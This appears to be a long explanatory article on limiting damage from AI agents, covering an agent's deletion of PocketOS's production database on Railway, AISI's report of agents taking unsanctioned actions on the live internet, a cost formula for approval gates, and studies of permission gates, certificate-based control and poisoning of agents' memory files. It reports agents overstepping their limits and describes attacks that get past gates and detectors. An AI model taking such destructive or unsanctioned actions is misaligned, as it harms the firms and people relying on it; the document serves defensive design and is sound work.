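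Detection was quick. Within 10 minutes, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive on X. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

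Railway already had an undo for deleted volumes, but it didn't cover the programming interface, which the agent used. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the interface destroyed them at once. Another customer had run into the same difference earlier that month, and an employee replied in Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. Scripts and agents therefore had no undo, even though they act much faster than people using a dashboard.

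After the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour recovery window to the interface. This gave customers longer to recover and also shortened the response, because they can now undo a deletion without waiting for Railway. Crane's 10 minutes would have left almost the whole window, but waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway would have used up more than 60% of it.

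Railway recovered the data. Crane had believed that the backups disappeared with the volume, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster. The old deletion route had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway now delays their deletion as well. PocketOS was lucky, and a firm can't plan around a recovery that its provider hasn't promised. One of Crane's demands is that providers publish how quickly they will recover data.

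The new window wouldn't help against every agent that destroys data. An agent with the database password could empty every table without deleting the volume. There would then be no volume deletion to undo, and the firm would need a backup from before the damage.

A narrower token might have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. The project tokens he describes are limited to one project and environment, so a token for changing production domains might still have been able to delete production volumes unless Railway also limited it by operation.

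### What an incident report times

Organisations often report how fast they responded to an incident, which is easy to mistake for how fast they noticed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation. AISI (2026) says it contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovery. Agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs.

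Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so more than two days passed between its start and its discovery. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. But if an agent had deleted someone's volume on the first day, a 48-hour window for restoring it would have closed before AISI's one-hour response began.

Other organisations wait far longer. Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, learned of an intrusion 84 days after it happened. A firm with the same delay that keeps backups for 30 days would have no copy left from before the intrusion.

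A firm can shorten its response time by practising. Detection time is harder to shorten because it depends on what the alarms monitor. A firm usually learns its detection time only after an incident, by working out when the first harmful action happened.

### When a gate pays for itself

A gate costs something on every action, including the harmless ones. Whether it is worth that cost depends on five other quantities:

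- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- m is the share of harmful actions that the gate misses.
- s is the chance of recovering in time.
- r is the cost of the repair when recovery succeeds.
- L is the full loss when it doesn't.

A harmful action that takes effect costs r with probability s and L with probability 1 − s. On average it costs s·r + (1 − s)L. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p times that amount. With a gate, only the share m gets through, but the firm also pays the gate's cost g every time. The gate is therefore worth having if

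g + p·m[s·r + (1 − s)L] < p[s·r + (1 − s)L]

which simplifies to

g < p(1 − m)[s·r + (1 − s)L]

In this example with invented figures, one action in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001), and the gate misses a tenth of harmful actions. A repair costs $5,000, and the full loss is $1,000,000.

| Chance of recovery in time (s) | Most that the gate is worth per action |
|---|---|
| 0 | $90 |
| 0.5 | About $45 |
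| 0.9 | About $9.40 |
| 0.99 | About $1.35 |
| 1 | $0.45 |

Suppose the gate is an engineer who spends a minute on each approval, at a cost of $1.50. Her review is easily worth the cost if deletions can't be undone, but slightly too expensive if 99% of them can be. Even then, two thirds of the remaining expected loss comes from the 1% of deletions where recovery fails. It would usually make sense to look for the cause of those failures, such as unread weekend alerts, before removing the gate.

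A gate and an undo partly substitute for each other. With neither, the firm in this example loses an average of $100 per action. The gate alone reduces this to $10, and an undo that works 99% of the time reduces it to about $1.50 without the gate. With both, the average loss is about $0.15, excluding the cost of running them.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) offers some evidence about realistic values of m and g. In its design, a gate checks each proposed tool call against a record of what the agent may do and has already done in the session. Muruaga tested 609 combinations of task and attack, inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the model's first legitimate one rather than waiting for the model to be tricked. Destructive attacks succeeded in 38.6% of cases without the gate and 4.0% with it, so the gate missed about a tenth of those that would otherwise have worked. The success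 rate of attempts to send data out fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the test environment, to zero.

The gate made 99% of its decisions in less than a quarter of a millisecond on an idle laptop processor. Its main drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. The share completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gate refused those actions outright. If a completed task is worth $20 to the firm (another invented figure), the 8.6-point drop loses the firm an average of $1.72 per task attempted. All of these tests used artificial environments, and Muruaga reports no data from a working deployment.

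Of the formula's inputs, p is the hardest to estimate. A firm could run its gate in shadow deployment and count the harmful proposals. If it found none in 10,000 actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate the gate would be worth up to $270 per irreversible action. An attacker can also raise p at will. The firm should calculate the gate's value separately for each kind of action, because an average over ticket-reading and volume deletion would not be accurate for either.

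A high s also needs evidence. If only an auditor reading the log would notice a failure, the modest scores in *CatchBench* are a reason to assume an s much lower than 0.99. The formula treats the gate's misses and recovery failures as unrelated, but one fault can cause both. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the data and made the backups look unavailable. A small firm that wouldn't survive a loss of $1,000,000 should probably pay more than the formula suggests, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

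### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Muruaga's design makes reversibility part of the gate's decision. For each action, it computes an impact score:

I = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor is between 0 and 1, and blast radius is how much of the system the action could affect. If the score exceeds a threshold, a person must approve the action, and the approval is valid once and only for that exact action.

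In an invented example, irreversibility has a weight of 0.5, blast radius 0.3 and sensitivity 0.2, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A permanent volume deletion with irreversibility 1, blast radius 0.6 and sensitivity 0.5 scores 0.78, so it needs approval. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and the firm lowers irreversibility to 0.1, the score falls to 0.33 and the deletion goes ahead without human approval. The approver then has one fewer decision to make and more attention for the others. But the firm chose these numbers, and 0.1 is too low if nobody reads alerts on weekends, because the 48 hours could pass before anyone notices the deletion.

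The design also limits the number of irreversible effects in a session. In one test the limit was two transfers, and the gate blocked the third. Such a limit can cap the damage from repeated mistakes even when the gate can't distinguish good transfers from bad ones.

### No record, no action

Detection and recovery both need evidence, so a firm may decide that no action runs unless its evidence is safely stored. Muruaga makes this one of six conditions that every action must meet. The others concern the agent's identity, its permissions and earlier actions, the task, any approval, and the purpose the user declared at the start. If the evidence store is unreachable, the gate refuses the action, even if the other five conditions are met.

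When the store is reachable, the gate writes the entry before the action runs. The entry contains the action, the agent, the permissions in force, the policy version and the decision. As in *CATP*, it does not contain the result. Muruaga concludes that no action can run without leaving evidence, which is true as long as every tool call goes through the gate and the store keeps what it receives.

The drawback of requiring a working log is that the agent stops when the log breaks. Suppose the gate and the log each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Each is down for almost nine hours a year, so an agent that needs both is idle for about 17.5 hours. If the agent needs only one of two log copies, and the copies also fail independently, log failures would stop it for about half a minute a year. In practice it would be longer, because copies tend to share a network or an administrator.

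Anyone who can break the log can also stop the work. The agent could fill the disk by accident if it writes long explanations into its log entries. The firm could limit the size of each entry and raise an alarm well before the disk is full.

Alternatively, the gate can write each entry to its own disk and forward it to the separate store later, so that short network failures don't stop anything. But until the gate forwards them, the newest entries are as exposed as those written since a log's last checkpoint. The firm would have to decide how many minutes of history it is willing to lose.

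### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing an action is a safe default only if nothing bad happens while the agent waits. An agent that restarts crashed servers is most useful during an outage, but the same outage may have taken down the log. If the gate fails closed when it can't write to the log, the agent can't repair the storage that the log needs. The problem is worse for an agent that controls a cooling system, where refusing to start a pump can itself cause harm.

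The cost formula also applies when the log is down but the gate still works. Assume the worst, that without a record the firm would never recover from a harmful action. With the earlier figures, each unrecorded action carries an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $10. The firm should therefore refuse a routine configuration edit that can wait until the afternoon, but allow the restart of a payment server whose downtime costs $500 a minute.

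The gate can fail open on logging and still enforce its rules. For example, it can continue to block deletions of production volumes while allowing a restart without a log entry. If the gate itself is down, no software checks the action, and a person should probably take over.

The argument against any such exception is that it lets an attacker act without leaving a record by breaking the log first. The firm can make this less attractive by choosing the exceptions in advance and restricting them to actions that are useful in an emergency and easy to reverse, such as a restart but not a deletion. Each exception should also end after a fixed time, and the planner should have no way to trigger it.

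*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate that lets agents change infrastructure only with a signed certificate. He and Yu oppose overrides that bypass the gate, because these remove the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. They would send emergency actions through the gate with narrower permissions, certificates that expire quickly, and a compulsory review afterwards. This works for an urgent action while the control layer is healthy, but helps less when the control layer itself has failed. He and Yu still count emergency access as a critical threat.

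### Staged commits, revocation and separate custody

A firm can also delay an effect so that people can review it first. Abdelwahab describes a Railway feature that collects changes into a batch, which takes effect only when someone deploys it. Before then, a person can read the differences and discard any of them. This is safer than an undo when nobody acts, because a staged deletion never happens, whereas a deletion with a 48-hour undo becomes permanent.

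Between approval and execution, though, the world can change. Sovereign Assurance Boundary deals with this by checking each action twice. For the deletion of volume 17, it would work like this:

1. A compiler turns the agent's proposal into a contract that names the target, the conditions before and after the action, and a way to roll it back.
2. A collector gathers evidence, such as the volume's label and recent traffic, and computes a digest of it.
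3. A scorer rates the consequences by adding up weighted values for blast radius, extra privileges, data sensitivity, irreversibility and uncertainty.
4. The score determines the checks. A harmless restart needs only fixed rules. A riskier action needs votes from several automated validators, and the riskiest also need signatures from people. Agents may never delete audit logs.
5. If the checks succeed, a component called the airlock signs a certificate for this contract and this evidence. The certificate has an expiry time.
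6. A broker, the only component that can change the infrastructure, verifies the certificate and compares the evidence with the current state. It then carries out the action and writes a separate record of the outcome.

Suppose a colleague moves live data onto volume 17 ten minutes after the engineers approve the volume's deletion. The broker would detect the new traffic and stop the deletion if the evidence included traffic. If the collector recorded only the label, the second check would compare one outdated label with another and find no difference.

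To support revocation, each certificate carries a counter's value from the time of signing, and the broker rejects any certificate with a value lower than the current one. The firm can therefore withdraw every outstanding permission by increasing the counter by one. This works only if the broker knows the current value. The gateway in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* never received notice of the withdrawal. In He and Yu's design, a broker refuses all high-consequence actions when it can't get fresh revocation data, and any stored copy of that data must expire. Revocation can't reverse a completed deletion, so the design can only mark the certificate so that people know to repair the damage.

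Separate custody means that no single party can perform an action, approve it and alter its record. The agent has no credentials for the infrastructure, and the validators' keys only let them vote. A thief who steals one validator's key gains one vote, but stealing the airlock's key is far more dangerous because the broker would accept any current certificate signed with it.

He and Yu leave the scorer, the compiler and the collector outside the trusted base, but all three belong inside it under the component test. If the scorer rates a dangerous deletion as harmless, only the fixed rules can keep the proposed deletion from reaching the volume. He and Yu acknowledge that the scorer can underestimate risk when dependencies are hidden, so the disagreement may only be about which components to call trusted.

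They tested a prototype on 500 proposed actions, each labelled safe or unsafe by three engineers, and ran the full set five times.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision by fixed rules alone, median | 1.84 ms |
| Decision with three validators, median | 185 ms |
| The same, 95th percentile | 380 ms |
| Broker's verification, median | 0.15 ms |
| Spread of a revocation to the brokers, 95th percentile | 12.4 ms |
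| Proposals sent to the checks that the engineers chose | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with a person reviewing everything | 68.2% |

Everything ran on one workstation, with simulated infrastructure and some synthetic evidence. Revocations would travel more slowly between real data centres. The table also omits the time people take to approve an action, which would exceed all the other delays combined.

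The 0.4% is hard to interpret. If it is a share of all 2,500 attempts, the prototype let through 10 unsafe actions, possibly the same two proposals in each of the five rounds. To use the cost formula, a firm would need m, the share of *unsafe* proposals that got through, which He and Yu don't report. Two misses would make m 4% if 50 of the 500 proposals were unsafe, and 20% if only 10 were.

### When harmful and normal writes look alike

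The rules so far assume that a gate or an alarm can recognise a harmful action. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which this is often impossible. Many agents that run on a user's own machine keep their instructions, settings and memories in ordinary files, and they have to rewrite some of those files to work. The operating system can detect that a file grew by 63 bytes, but not whether those bytes are a useful note or a false one.

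The study recorded an agent at work on four kinds of task: coding, research, operations and general assistance. It then tested defences against 23 kinds of harmful change to the agent's own files. Prevention meant making files read-only, in steps:

| Files locked | Kinds of harmful change blocked | Normal writes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Persona files | 9% | 98% |
| All instructions | 39% | 88% |
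| Instructions and settings | 61% | 70% |
| The same, plus the main memory file | 70% | 56% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Locking the instructions and settings did not affect the coding and research agents, because they never wrote to those files. The operations agent changes settings all the time, and only 11% of its normal writes still worked.

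The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever a file changes. It caught every harmful change, but it also raised an alarm for an average of 84% of normal writes, so an engineer would soon ignore it. A better detector learned the usual size and timing of writes for each kind of work. For 11 of the 23 kinds of harmful change, it caught at least 80% of attempts in every kind of work. For another four, all changes to memory, it caught fewer than half in at least one kind of work because the changes looked too much like the agent's own notes.

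The better detector also raised false alarms on 8% of the operations agent's normal writes. At that rate, the 1,677 writes the agent made during 150 tasks would trigger about 134 false alarms, or almost one per task. The rate for the coding agent was 36%, but it comes from only about ten writes in each test and could easily be far off.

Recovery worked in all 640 trials in which the backups were intact. These trials assumed detection, so they show only that restoring a file works once someone knows it needs restoring. In 80 further trials, the backups were lost along with the file, and recovery failed every time. This is a strong reason to keep backups where the agent can't write, at least under a separate account. Restoring also discards good work. The operations agent lost an average of 4 writes when backups were made every 5 writes, and 35 when they were made every 60.

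Recovery is harder when a false note is discovered late. The newest backup may already contain the note, while an older one lacks weeks of useful notes. An engineer could remove only the false notes, but she would have to judge each note by its meaning. The agent may also have already turned a false note into an instruction, in which case restoring the memory file isn't enough.

Chen and colleagues recommend locking the instructions and settings, using the detector that learns each kind of work, and making a backup every 15 writes. They say this closes all but four of the 23 kinds of change. By their own threshold of 80% detection, it closes 21 for the research agent but only 17 for the operations agent, and it would leave the operations agent unable to do most of its job. The recommendation suits agents that rarely change their own settings, unlike the firm's operations agent.

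Muruaga's gate had a similar limit with ordinary tools. Of the 18 attacks that got past it, 14 were calendar entries and changes to scheduled payments in the same class of action as the user's own task. The other four were file deletions that got through because a rule was missing, and the firm could fix those by adding it.

When a gate can't recognise a harmful write, the firm can still limit its effects. Suppose the agent's memory contains a false note that production volumes are safe to delete. The note may lead the agent to request a deletion, but the gate will refuse if it treats everything in memory as unverified and takes the volume's label from its own inventory. The firm could also record the source of each memory. If an engineer later found false statements in one supplier's documents, they could then remove every note that came from those documents and keep the rest.
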